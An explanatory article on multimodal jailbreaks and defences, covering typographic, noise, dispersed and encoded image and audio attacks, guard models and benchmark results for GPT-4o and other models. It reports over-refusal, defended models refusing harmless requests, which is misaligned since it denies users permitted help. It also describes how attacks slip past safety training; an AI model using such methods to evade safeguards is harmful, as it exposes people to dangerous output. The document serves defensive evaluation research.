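# Why defences against multimodal jailbreaks perform unevenly, and how to measure the gap between them

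## How images and sound carry attacks, and where defences act

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, and an audio-language model is one that also takes sound. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model give the harmful answer anyway. Images and recordings allow methods of attack that typed text does not. Researchers have proposed many defences, but the same defence can reduce one attack's success rate to almost zero and leave another's about the same. This unevenness comes partly from how developers build the models and partly from how researchers measure success.

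### From pixels and sound to an answer

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as having three parts: an encoder, a language model already trained on text, and an interface between the two. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a recording into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. The language model splits typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The interface, usually a small network, converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model takes, so that they can join the same sequence as the vectors for the surrounding text. The language model uses the whole sequence to generate its answer one token at a time.

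Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba's Qwen group (Qwen, 2025), follows this design. A two-layer connecting network merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring image features into one vector. The first stage of training adjusts only this network and leaves the encoder and language model unchanged. Later stages train all three together.

Sound needs one more step. According to Qwen (2026), the group's later model Qwen3.5-Omni first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. An encoder then turns the spectrogram into vectors, each covering about a sixth of a second, and these join text and images in one sequence. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model with an audio encoder that stayed frozen throughout training and a two-layer adapter that fits the encoder's output to the language model.

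Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, put the path into three lines of notation. Each input Xᵢ (the text, the image, the recording) passes through its own encoder, a fusion step combines the results, and an output stage produces the answer Y:

Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ),  Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ),  Y = g(Z)

An ordinary user controls only the model's inputs. Whoever runs the model can intervene at any stage of processing, and defences differ mainly in which stage they choose.

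Some newer "native" models learn to handle images and text together, instead of having a ready-made encoder attached to an existing language model. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, tracked how the vectors change from layer to layer in both kinds of model. In models with an attached encoder, the text vectors change early and the image vectors only later, while in native models the two begin to adjust to each other sooner. A defence that reads or alters the vectors at one layer may therefore need refitting before it is used on the other kind of model.

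### Why this leaves openings

Jain and colleagues note that safety training is commonly strongest for text, and an encoder gives the model vectors that text training never included. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by giving several models the same harmful requests twice, once as text alone and once as text with an image. Every model, including the commercial ones, refused less often when the request came with an image. To check whether the images had made the requests less clear, they had the two commercial models from the test compare the paired versions, and these models found the same intent in nearly all the pairs. Most of the answers that were not refusals also engaged with the harmful request.

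Zhang and colleagues argue that the models had a safety mechanism that images failed to trigger, rather than no mechanism for images at all. They looked at the hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes between its input and its output, and found a region that leads to refusal. Harmful text falls inside this region, but harmful requests with images mostly fall outside it. When the researchers pushed the hidden states of image inputs into the region, the models began to refuse, even when the request was harmless. This intervention is stronger evidence than the earlier observation that images shift the hidden states and refusals fall at the same time.

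A study of individual neurons supports the same conclusion. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each type of typed query (harmful, harmless and neutral) with a range of image conditions, from no image to photographs of harmful scenes. Whether a model refused depended mainly on the typed query, and a harmful photograph beside a harmless query seldom led to a refusal. The study also located a small set of neurons that drive refusals of harmful text, and switching these off reduced refusals whatever the image. It found no comparable set for harmful images, even in native models, so joint training on images and text has not closed the gap by itself.

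The two studies seem to disagree on one point, since most models that Li and colleagues tested still refused a harmful typed query when a picture came with it. The likely explanation is that moving harmful content out of the typed text weakens refusal more than merely adding a picture does. Still, in one of their models a harmful image lowered refusals of harmful queries, and in another any image, even a blank one, raised them.

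A separate weakness lies outside the model, in the filters that many services use to screen typed text before the model receives it. If the typed text only asks the model to deal with the attached picture, even an excellent text filter has nothing to flag.

### Classes of attack

A typographic attack puts the harmful request into the image as written words, next to innocent-looking typed text. It relies on the model's ability to read text in images, which developers train on purpose because users want models to read scanned documents and screenshots. Qwen, for example, included text-reading data from the first training stage. But reading the words can also lead a model to refuse, because it partly reactivates the safety training the model received on text. Under a neutral typed query, Li and colleagues found that models refused harmful words shown in an image more often than harmful photographs.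 Typographic attacks therefore work much better on some target models (the models a defence is meant to protect) than on others.

Optimised noise consists of small changes to pixels or to a waveform, computed to push the model towards a harmful answer. Jain and colleagues formulate the attack as a search for the change δ that makes harmful output most likely, under a size limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that keeps the change hard for a person to notice. The search is easiest with access to the model's internals, but noise computed on one model can also work on others, particularly if the models are similar or share an encoder. Encoders acquire their vulnerability to such noise during their earlier training as stand-alone image or speech networks. The effect depends on fine detail, which a defender can destroy by blurring or compressing the input.

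In a dispersed attack, the harmful request is spread over several parts of an image, or between image and text, so that no part looks harmful alone. For example, a photograph of a medicine bottle and a question about quantities are each harmless alone but may be harmful together. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines cases of this kind, in which the text looks harmless and only the image reveals what it is about, and attributes the safety failure to the absence of openly harmful text. The method predates image input. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe text attacks that split a request into pieces that each pass the filter, then leave the model to combine them.

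An encoded attack states the whole request in a form that the model can work out but that its safety training did not cover. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to attacks on text models that used ciphers and program code. Liu and colleagues list similar attacks in other media, such as requests drawn as flowcharts or spelled out letter by letter in speech. A defence that reads printed words out of a picture recovers a typographic request in plain language, but an encoded request is still in code after it is extracted.

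For sound, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by four layers at which they intervene:

- Meaning: the words themselves. The attacker reads a text jailbreak aloud, wraps the request in a story or buries it among harmless talk.
- Manner of speaking: accent, emotion, apparent age or pace. The request stays the same or nearly so, and the model's behaviour may still change.
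- Signal: the waveform. Optimised noise belongs here, and so do everyday effects such as echo, compression and background music, which nobody has tuned against the model.
- Internal embedding: the vectors or audio tokens that stand for the sound inside the model.

An accurate transcript keeps the first layer but discards the second, so a defence that works from transcripts has less information than one that works from the recording itself.

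Real attacks mix these classes. Liu and colleagues describe a method that combines written words, a harmful generated picture and optimised noise in a single image. A defence that removes the noise must still handle the words and the picture.

### Where defences act

The survey by Liu and colleagues groups defences by whether they act at the input, the encoder, the generating model or the output. The survey by Feng and colleagues divides them into guard models, methods that need training and methods that don't. Liu's grouping is the better guide to what a defence will miss, because it shows where the defence acts between input and answer.

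The first defence is to clean the input, by smoothing or compressing an image or adding random noise to a recording, or to have another model rewrite the request. Jain and colleagues judge that cleaning takes few resources and is easy to install, but is of limited use against attacks that do not depend on fragile noise. A sentence printed in large letters, for example, is still legible after a slight blur. Rewriting goes further than cleaning, as two methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues show. BlueSuffix purifies the image, rewrites the text and adds a protective ending to it. ECSO turns a risky image into text so that the language model's text safeguards can act on it.

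Warning prompts add an instruction to the user's input without altering the input itself. The instruction typically tells the model to check the picture and text for harmful content and refuse if there is any. AdaShield keeps a pool of such prompts and picks the one closest in meaning to the current input. This is the easiest defence to install because it doesn't change the model, but it relies entirely on the target model's existing ability to recognise harm.

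A guard model is a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it labels unsafe. Llama Guard is a well-known guard for text, and VoiceShield, built on the speech recogniser Whisper, screens spoken requests. An input guard can judge only the kind of material it takes in, so a text guard can't detect a typographic attack unless something first extracts the words from the image. Format is less of a problem for an output guard, because the answer is usually plain text however the request arrived. But an output guard can act only once there is an answer to screen, and if it doesn't receive the image, it may miss harm that depends on it.

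Steering works inside the model while it runs. Some methods push the model's hidden states towards refusal by adding a vector to them. ASTRA does this for images and SARSteer for sound. Other methods act at the last step, where the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. CoCA strengthens the influence of a safety prompt on those probabilities, and Immune guides the choice of token with safety scores from a second model. These methods all require access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model through an API normally can't apply them.

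Finally, safety training changes the model itself. VLGuard is a dataset of harmless and harmful images with matching instructions, which developers can use to train a model to refuse. Sim-CLIP trains the image encoder to give nearly the same vectors for an image with and without optimised noise. Zhang and colleagues' MMAligner trains a model so that harmful requests with images fall inside the refusal boundary that already exists for text. They argue that external guards do not robustly protect openly released models, because anyone who has the model's files can bypass or remove the guards. But that person can also retrain the model to undo its safety training.

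### Attack success rate and over-refusal rate

Comparing defences requires a judge, a rule, model or person that decides whether an answer is harmful. The simplest judge is a list of stock refusal phrases. An answer that contains one of them counts as a refusal, and any other answer counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues first labelled answers with such a list, then gave those that contained none of the phrases to a language model, which caught refusals in less standard wording.

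Take n harmful requests x₁ to xₙ. An attack A turns each into an input A(xᵢ), and the defended model returns an answer yᵢ. Let J equal 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(A(xᵢ), yᵢ)

that is, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack, defence and scoring rule. For m harmless requests u₁ to uₘ with answers v₁ to vₘ, let R equal 1 if the system refuses and 0 if it does not. The over-refusal rate, which Feng and colleagues call the benign refusal rate, is

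ORR = (1/m) · Σⱼ R(uⱼ, vⱼ)

A defence that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero against any attack, because every J is 0. It also turns away every honest user, because every R is 1. The over-refusal rate is zero for a system that never refuses, but such a system offers no protection.

A defence can lower the attack success rate without detecting any attacks. Suppose a model has attack success rate a and over-refusal rate r, and a defence ignores the input and refuses a random fraction p of all requests. The attack success rate falls to (1 − p)a, and the over-refusal rate rises to r + p(1 − r). If p is one half, the success rate of every attack halves. A lower attack success rate is therefore evidence of detection only if it is lower than random refusal would achieve at the same over-refusal rate. Both rates are needed to judge a defence, and the pair it produces at one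 setting is its operating point.

Subtracting the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% does not give the attack success rate, because some responses neither refuse nor help the attacker. For example, a model may misread a picture and give a rambling description of it.

### One defence, several outcomes

An attack success rate applies only to the attack it was measured on, and rates can differ greatly between attacks. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield as an input guard for a set of openly available audio-language models. It almost entirely stopped spoken jailbreaks that state the harmful request outright, but made hardly any difference against an attack that retries each request in different voices, accents and emotions. Part of this difference comes from how success is counted, because the repeated attack succeeds if any one attempt gets through, so the guard has to catch them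 all. Counting can't explain all of it, since the guard also barely reduced the success of an attack that buries the request among harmless talk, which involves no such retries. The guard also raised the over-refusal rate, which affects honest users regardless of which attack is used.

VoiceShield brought a moderate improvement on average across the attacks tested, but its effect on almost every individual attack differed from that average. A best-of-suite success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in a fixed set succeeds, would reveal weak spots that the average hides. It still covers only the attacks in the set, and an adaptive attack, designed or adjusted against the defence being tested, may do better than all of them. Jain and colleagues observe that researchers often tailor defences to particular classes of attack, so such unevenness is to be expected.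 Evaluators still need to determine, in each case, how much of the gap between two results comes from the defence and how much from the choice of attacks, target model and judge.

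## Thirteen add-on defences tested against four image attacks on one model

Keeping the target model, harmful requests and scoring rule the same is one way to find out how much of the unevenness comes from the defences. OmniSafeBench-MM, a benchmark and software toolbox released in December 2025, did this for thirteen defences, testing each on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against the same four image attacks. All thirteen are add-ons, which work on the model's input or its answer and leave the model unchanged.

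### Two benchmarks and their coverage

The full toolbox contains 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models, and its harmful requests cover nine areas of risk, divided into 50 categories. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful, fulfils the request and is fairly detailed. No single experiment uses the whole toolbox. The developers tested only MiniGPT-4 against the five attacks that need access to a model's internals, and tested a range of commercial and open models against the other eight. The defence tests on GPT-4o use four of those eight, so they leave out optimised noise, which some of the thirteen defences are mainly meant to stop.

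*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and smaller comparison, with six attacks, four defences and six open models, but it includes noise attacks. Three of its attacks put harmful content into a picture and three optimise the pixels. It uses 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Its results table has gaps because it tests two of the defences only on the attacks they were built for. It tests CIDER, which looks for optimised noise, only on noise attacks, and AdaShield, which adds a warning prompt, only on the other three. Both did well on those attacks. OmniSafeBench-MM shows how CIDER performs on other kinds of attack, which operators need to know because they can't choose who attacks them.

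The four attacks in the GPT-4o test hide the request in different ways. FigStep is a typographic attack. HIMRD and CS-DJ are dispersed attacks. HIMRD splits the request between image and text, while CS-DJ breaks it up inside one picture crowded with distracting material. MML comes closest to an encoded attack. It puts a disguised request in the picture and relies on the typed text to get the model to decode it.

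### The results on GPT-4o

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The second column shows whether the defence works on the input or on the answer.

| Defence | Works on | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 |
| AdaShield | input | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 |
| UniGuard | input | 3.53 | 6.33 | 49.53 | 3.87 |
| DPS | input | 10.47 | 3.13 | 42.13 | 5.00 |
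| JailGuard | input | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 |
| ECSO | input | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 |
| CIDER | input | 3.20 | 9.20 | 55.47 | 10.13 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | input | 19.07 | 8.47 | 55.60 | 3.00 |
| LlavaGuard | input | 21.40 | 9.20 | 56.27 | 12.13 |
| QGuard | input | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | input | 21.60 | 9.40 | 55.67 | 1.27 |
| MLLM-Protector | answer | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
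| ShieldLM | answer | 21.07 | 9.07 | 56.27 | 7.20 |
| Llama Guard 3 | answer | 18.40 | 8.53 | 19.93 | 7.60 |

No defence halves the success rate of all four attacks. CIDER and QGuard have nearly opposite results on two of them. CIDER cuts the success rate of CS-DJ from 23.00% to 3.20% but leaves MML at 55.47%, while QGuard leaves CS-DJ at 18.67% and cuts MML to 0.13%. Someone who tested on only one of these attacks could therefore choose CIDER or conclude that it does nothing, depending on whether they used CS-DJ or MML.

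Every rate in the table equals a whole number of successes out of 1,500, so each was probably measured on 1,500 requests. With that many, chance can easily move a rate by a percentage point or two if the model generates fresh answers for each test. The small reductions in the LlavaGuard row may therefore be due to chance, but the large differences in the table can't be.

The commentary on these results is less reliable than the table. It says input-side defences weaken against MML, although QGuard, an input-side defence, has the lowest MML rate. It also ranks DPS second against FigStep, at 3.13%, which leaves out QGuard's lower rate of 2.60%.

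### Guard models that screen the input

LlavaGuard has the narrowest scope because it judges only the image. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) designed it to clean up image datasets and check the output of image generators. It is a small vision-language model that takes an image and a written safety policy with nine categories, such as violence, self-harm and animal cruelty. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the category, and a reason. An operator can edit the policy, for example to allow pictures of weapons, and the verdict should change to match.

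Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard on a research collection of images, most of which depict violence or hate, and added web images for the categories it lacked. This teaches a model to recognise harmful scenes. But a FigStep picture is a few lines of text on a plain background, and in a dispersed attack the picture holds only part of the request. LlavaGuard also doesn't consider what the user typed. It is therefore unsurprising that all four attacks got through at nearly their original rates, and the result is little evidence of how well LlavaGuard recognises the harmful images it was made to detect.

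Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes Llama Guard 4 as a classifier with 12 billion parameters that accepts text and several images and can screen either the user's input or the model's answer. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, lists which of 14 hazard categories it violates. Meta's guide for developers, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, adds that the guard judges the text and the image together and is not meant for images alone. It also does not support images made by generative AI, which attackers can still use.

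The joint-judgement explanation fits the HIMRD column well. HIMRD splits the request between text and image, so a guard has to combine the two. Three guards that check both, Llama Guard 4, QGuard and GuardReasoner-VL (which reasons in writing before giving a verdict), reduce HIMRD from 12.87% to between 1% and 3%. LlavaGuard, which checks only the image, leaves it at 12.13%.

Llama Guard 4 takes in both halves of the prompt, but it makes almost no difference to the other three attacks, FigStep, CS-DJ and MML. Its failure on FigStep is surprising because the request appears in plain words. Part of the reason may be that the guard is weaker on images generally. About three quarters of its training data was text only. In Meta's tests, with the guard screening answers, it caught 69% of unsafe cases in English text but only 41% when the conversation included a single image, with similar false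 alarm rates (11% and 9%). It caught 61% when there were several images, so the amount of image content alone does not explain the weakness.

QGuard works differently. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *QGuard*, do no safety training at all. They take an ordinary vision-language model with four billion parameters, InternVL-2.5, and put 35 yes-or-no questions to it about the user's input, for example whether the input contains threatening language. For each question they record the probability the model assigns to "yes". The questions fall into four groups, and QGuard arranges questions and groups as a graph, in which the link from a question to its group has that probability as its weight. It then runs PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them, and computes a risk score

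R = Σₙ PR(n) · Σₘ w(n→m)

where PR(n) is the PageRank of point n in the graph and w(n→m) is the weight of the link from n to m. If R is above a threshold θ, QGuard blocks the input.

QGuard's risk score rises when many of its questions get a fairly confident "yes", even if none of them identifies what the user is after. This may be why QGuard stops nearly every MML input, while Llama Guard 4, given the same text and image, stops hardly any. A classifier that has to match the input to a hazard category may need to decode the disguised request first, whereas QGuard may only need to detect that the input as a whole looks suspicious. This is a guess, and the CS-DJ results count against any simple version of it, because those inputs are also strange and QGuard lets most of them through.

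Lee and colleagues report good results for QGuard, but two features of their test favour it. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful inputs a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a mixed set of images and text, QGuard scored 0.81 and the vision version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.41. They chose QGuard's threshold, θ, separately for each dataset to get the best result, while Llama Guard's was fixed at 0.5. They list the need for such thresholds as a limitation. Also, the 1,680 harmful items all came from one collection, MM-SafetyBench, and the 2,001 harmless ones came from another, made up of captioning and question-answering tasks. A guard could do well partly by telling the two kinds of picture apart. Even so, QGuard caught only 23% of the harmful requests about financial advice.

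CS-DJ gets past the guard models but rarely succeeds against defences that examine or alter the picture. CIDER, JailGuard and UniGuard each reduce its success rate to between 3% and 4%. The attack depends on showing the model an unusual picture, so detecting such pictures or disrupting their arrangement may be enough to stop it, even without interpreting the request. The table can't confirm this, because the four attacks differ in wording, picture and how they divide the request. *MMJailBench* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the framing of the prompt, the content of the image and the interaction between them as separate factors.

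### Guard models that screen the answer

GPT-4o has already decoded the attack by the time a guard screens its harmful answer, and MLLM-Protector relies on this most heavily. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) built it from two language models. The smaller one, the detector, reads only the answer and scores it for harmlessness. If the score is too low, the larger one rewrites the answer, using the user's typed text as a guide, so that the user gets a harmless reply on the same subject instead of a stock refusal.

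In the researchers' own tests on LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, MLLM-Protector reduced FigStep's success rate from 79% to 6%. Results varied more by topic on MM-SafetyBench. When images combined a generated picture with printed words, the rate of harmful answers about illegal activity fell from 77% to zero, but the rate for pornography fell only from 53% to 42%. A defence's effectiveness can therefore vary by topic as well as by attack, and a single success rate for each attack also hides the differences between topics.

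On GPT-4o the same defence reduces MML from 56.60% to 0.27%, which is strong evidence that the harm was obvious in the answers even when the attack had disguised the request. This makes ShieldLM's result hard to explain, because it also works on answers but leaves MML almost unchanged at 56.27%. The commentary in the OmniSafeBench-MM paper groups ShieldLM with Llama Guard 3 and gives both a consistently low range of about 8% to 21%, but that range fits only Llama Guard 3.

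The design of ShieldLM suggests two possible causes. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a text model with 14 billion parameters on about 13,000 query-answer pairs in English and Chinese. The model reads the query, the answer and any rules the operator has written, then gives a verdict with an explanation. The first possible cause is that MML queries differ from the training queries, which came from collections of harmful questions written out in text. The typed text of an MML query doesn't state the request, and ShieldLM can't read the picture. The second is that the guard may have judged a harmful answer in the light of a harmless-looking question. MLLM-Protector's detector can't make that mistake because it never receives the question.

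The settings could also explain the result. ShieldLM can label an answer safe, unsafe or "controversial", and Zhang and colleagues trained it to decide controversial cases by whichever rule the operator supplies, strict or loose. In their own tests, they counted any remaining "controversial" verdict as unsafe. A tester who lets those answers through gets a weaker defence. ShieldLM's accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 89% on their own data and between 72% and 85% on three other collections, so its near-total failure on MML is more likely to reflect the unfamiliar input or the settings than a general inability to recognise harm.

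All three answer guards do poorly against CS-DJ. With MLLM-Protector, the best of them, the attack success rate is 14.87%. This may be because the answers CS-DJ obtains are less openly harmful, or because they look harmful only alongside the original request, which none of these guards receives in readable form.

### The missing over-refusal rates

The table has no over-refusal rates, so its rows are not complete operating points. This matters most for the lowest attack success rates. Random refusal would reduce all four attacks by the same proportion, and QGuard leaves 81% of CS-DJ's successes in place, so random refusal could account for at most about a 19% reduction in each attack. QGuard's near-zero rate on MML must therefore come from something specific to MML inputs, but that could be their format. If QGuard blocks every picture that contains disguised content and instructions for decoding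 it, it will also block puzzles and classroom exercises in the same format.

To check, a tester would need harmless requests that look like the attacks, because a guard that reacts to format would not block ordinary photographs with ordinary questions. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a later benchmark for guard models that covers 22 attack variants, includes a test of this general kind. It pairs harmless images with text patterns to make queries that are harmless as a whole, and measures how often guards refuse them.

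The developers of the individual guards report some drawbacks. Pi and colleagues found that MLLM-Protector's detector wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless answers in conversations about images. The user may lose little, because MLLM-Protector then rewrites the answer. With it, LLaVA-7B's score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, fell only from 62.0 to 60.8. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a false alarm rate of 9% on answers in conversations with images. Meta also says that in some internal tests, refusals rose more when the guard screened inputs, which is how the OmniSafeBench-MM developers used it, than when it screened answers. These figures don't come from the GPT-4o test, so they can't be set beside the success rates in the table.

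MMJ-Bench comes closer, because it measures both protection and usefulness. Weng and colleagues ran each defended model on MM-Vet, a set of ordinary tasks such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic, scored from 0 to 1. JailGuard lowered Qwen-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.25 and that of the smaller MiniGPT-4 from 0.23 to 0.04. CIDER also lowered every model's score. The researchers attribute these losses to the two detectors mistaking harmless inputs for attacks. They describe AdaShield as having little or even a positive effect on usefulness, which was true for most models, but LLaVA-1.5's score dropped from 0.31 to 0.15. A model can lose MM-Vet points by answering badly as well as by refusing, so the score is not an over-refusal rate. It does show that CIDER's good results against noise came with a loss of usefulness, and the same may be true of its 3.20% on CS-DJ.

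### How much undefended models differ

The results above are all for GPT-4o. Models in OmniSafeBench-MM with no add-on defence differ from one another about as much as the defences do. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.73 | 4.20 | 15.27 | 5.13 |
| GPT-4o | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.00 | 15.80 | 50.67 | 30.60 |
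| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.27 | 4.20 | 7.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 | 21.60 | 28.33 | 54.73 | 44.33 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 25.60 | 44.53 | 0.33 | 24.53 |

Eleven of the thirteen defences reduce MML's success rate by less than switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 does. The models' ranking also depends on the attack. DeepSeek-VL2, an open model, is the worst of the six against FigStep but by far the best against MML.

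DeepSeek-VL2 probably never decoded the disguised requests in MML. It is unlikely to have recognised them as harmful, given that it complied with nearly half of the FigStep requests. The developers also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it followed the request, and these scores are better evidence. On MML, DeepSeek-VL2 averaged 1.19, close to the minimum, while Claude Sonnet 4, which seldom gave harmful answers, averaged 2.27. Even a refusal usually addresses the request to some extent, so an average as low as 1.19 suggests that DeepSeek-VL2's replies had little to do with what was asked.

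Weng and colleagues observed such failures in older models. When attacked with FigStep, InstructBLIP repeated the words in the picture, and MiniGPT-4 replied that it couldn't generate images, although it hadn't been asked to. The HarmBench classifier, one of the study's two judges, gave the attack a low success rate on both models, with 14% for InstructBLIP. GPT-4, the other judge, put the InstructBLIP rate at 54%, apparently because it counted a description of harmful content as harmful. Qwen-VL, which had the highest MM-Vet score of the six models, was among the most vulnerable to FigStep and the least vulnerable to optimised noise. Weng and colleagues suggest that understanding pictures better makes a model easier to attack with meaningful ones. If so, protection that depends on misunderstanding will disappear as developers improve the model, unless its safety training improves too.

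A model that can't follow an attack is also unsuitable for testing defences against it. OmniSafeBench-MM tested two defences that need access to the model, safety training with VLGuard and the decoding method CoCA, on LLaVA-1.5. CS-DJ never succeeded on that model even without a defence, so the test can't show whether either method stops it. MML's success rate rose after VLGuard training, from 0.67% to 1.13% according to the paper's table, or from 0.93% to 1.73% according to its text. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that safety training can open new weaknesses. If each rate is again based on 1,500 requests, the table's figures mean 10 harmful answers before training and 17 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

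## Safety fine-tuning and warning prompts: fewer harmful answers, more refusals

CS-DJ never succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, but typographic attacks do. In February 2024, VLGuard's developers reported that their safety fine-tuning stopped one typographic attack completely. A month later, AdaShield's developers reported that a warning prompt worked nearly as well. Both defences try to make the target model itself refuse harmful requests. When other teams later gave harmless requests to models with these defences, the models refused many of those too.

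### How VLGuard retrains a model

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) examined how fine-tuning (further training) on pictures with questions and answers affects a text model's safety training. The researchers gave the same typed questions, without pictures, to the text model Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it. The questions came from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. Vicuna answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions and LLaVA 26.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the safe ones, 91.2% against 74.0%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on pictures makes a model forget part of its safety training. They also found harmful material in LLaVA's training data, but removing it restored only some of the lost safety.

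VLGuard is a fine-tuning dataset of 2,000 pictures, with instructions and answers written by a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. If GPT-4 judged a picture harmful, it wrote one instruction about it and an answer explaining why the picture is unsafe. If it judged the picture harmless, it wrote a safe instruction with a helpful answer and a harmful instruction with a refusal. Because the same harmless picture appears with both a helpful answer and a refusal, a model trained on these pairs has to take the instruction into account. Harmful pictures always lead to a refusal, so they provide no such contrast.

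Developers can mix VLGuard's data into a model's original training or use it to train a finished model, which is called post-hoc fine-tuning. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc fine-tuning took less than an hour on two graphics processors and reduced FigStep's success rate from 90.40% to 0.00%. On VLGuard's own test pictures, the rate at which the model answered harmful instructions about harmless pictures fell from 87.46% to 0.90%, and the rate for harmful pictures fell from 72.62% to 0.23%. These rates were measured by checking the model's answers against a list of refusal phrases.

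Training on a text-only safety dataset made LLaVA refuse typed harmful requests, but FigStep still succeeded 87.00% of the time. FigStep therefore can't have worked only because LLaVA had forgotten its earlier text safety training.

The paper also gives early evidence that this training can make a model refuse safe questions. After training on VLGuard alone, the model answered only 41.6% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 91.2%. About two thirds of the VLGuard pairs end in a refusal, so a model can do well on them by refusing most of the time. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training data cut the share of refusals in the mix to about a quarter, and the model then answered 80.8% of the safe questions. On this test, it was less overcautious than Vicuna, the text model it came from, which answered 74.0%. XSTest has no pictures, though, so it doesn't show whether the model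 refuses safe questions about pictures, where VLGuard mainly changes its responses.

### How AdaShield builds and chooses its prompts

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) leaves the model unchanged and adds instructions to its input. One version, AdaShield-S, uses the same handwritten prompt for every request. The prompt tells the model to check the image for harmful text or objects, then consider the image and instruction together. If the content is harmful, the model should answer "I am sorry". Otherwise, it should carry out the instruction.

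The researchers tested these elements by removing them. Removing the exact words of refusal raised FigStep's success rate on CogVLM, an open vision-language model, from zero to 80.77%. Some of that increase may come from the judge, another list of refusal phrases that includes "I am sorry". Removing the final instruction to carry out safe requests lowered CogVLM's score on MM-Vet, the set of ordinary picture tasks, from 45.9 to 14.3 out of 100.

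The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, first builds a pool of prompts:

1. The target model receives a harmful training query with the handwritten prompt.
2. If it gives a harmful answer, a second language model reads the failed prompt and the answer, and writes a better prompt.
3. The target model tries again with the new prompt, and the two models repeat the exchange until the target refuses.
4. The researchers test the successful prompt on other harmful queries and discard it if it fails too often.
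5. GPT-4 rewords the surviving prompts for variety, and the pool stores each one that still works beside the query it came from.

AdaShield-A uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn text and images into comparable vectors, to produce one vector for a request's typed text and one for its picture. It joins the two and compares the result with the stored queries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If the similarity to the closest query is above 0.7, it adds the prompt belonging to that query. Otherwise it treats the request as harmless and adds nothing.

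On LLaVA-1.5-13B, FigStep's success rate fell from 70.47% to 26.05% with the fixed prompt and to 10.47% with the adaptive prompts. On CogVLM and MiniGPT-v2, both kinds of prompt reduced it to zero. The fixed prompt also lowered MiniGPT-v2's MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4, leaving the model nearly useless, while the adaptive prompts lowered it only to 13.9.

That recovery is weak evidence that AdaShield-A leaves harmless requests unaffected. MM-Vet's questions are about everyday pictures and probably fall below the similarity threshold, in which case AdaShield-A adds no warning prompt. A harmless request that resembles a stored attack would still get one, and some of these prompts are very broad. One example in the paper, written for requests about financial advice, tells the model to refuse "any financial-related activities".

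### Refusals of harmless requests

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, asked why vision-language models seemed so easy both to attack and to defend. They found that VLGuard and AdaShield also worked well on attack datasets they were not designed for, then tested whether the defended models still answered harmless requests. They asked the models to describe the harmless pictures from VLGuard. They also gave them typed questions from MM-SafetyBench that its developers had reworded to remove the harmful content, sometimes with a blank picture. The defended models refused a large share of both, which the researchers call over-prudence. The researchers also found that phrase lists and model judges often give different results when used to judge whether an attack succeeded.

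*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (NeurIPS 2025) shows refusal rates only as bars without values. The absolute rates on the second test are also hard to interpret, because some of the questions made no sense without their pictures. The researchers therefore looked mainly at the change from the undefended model.

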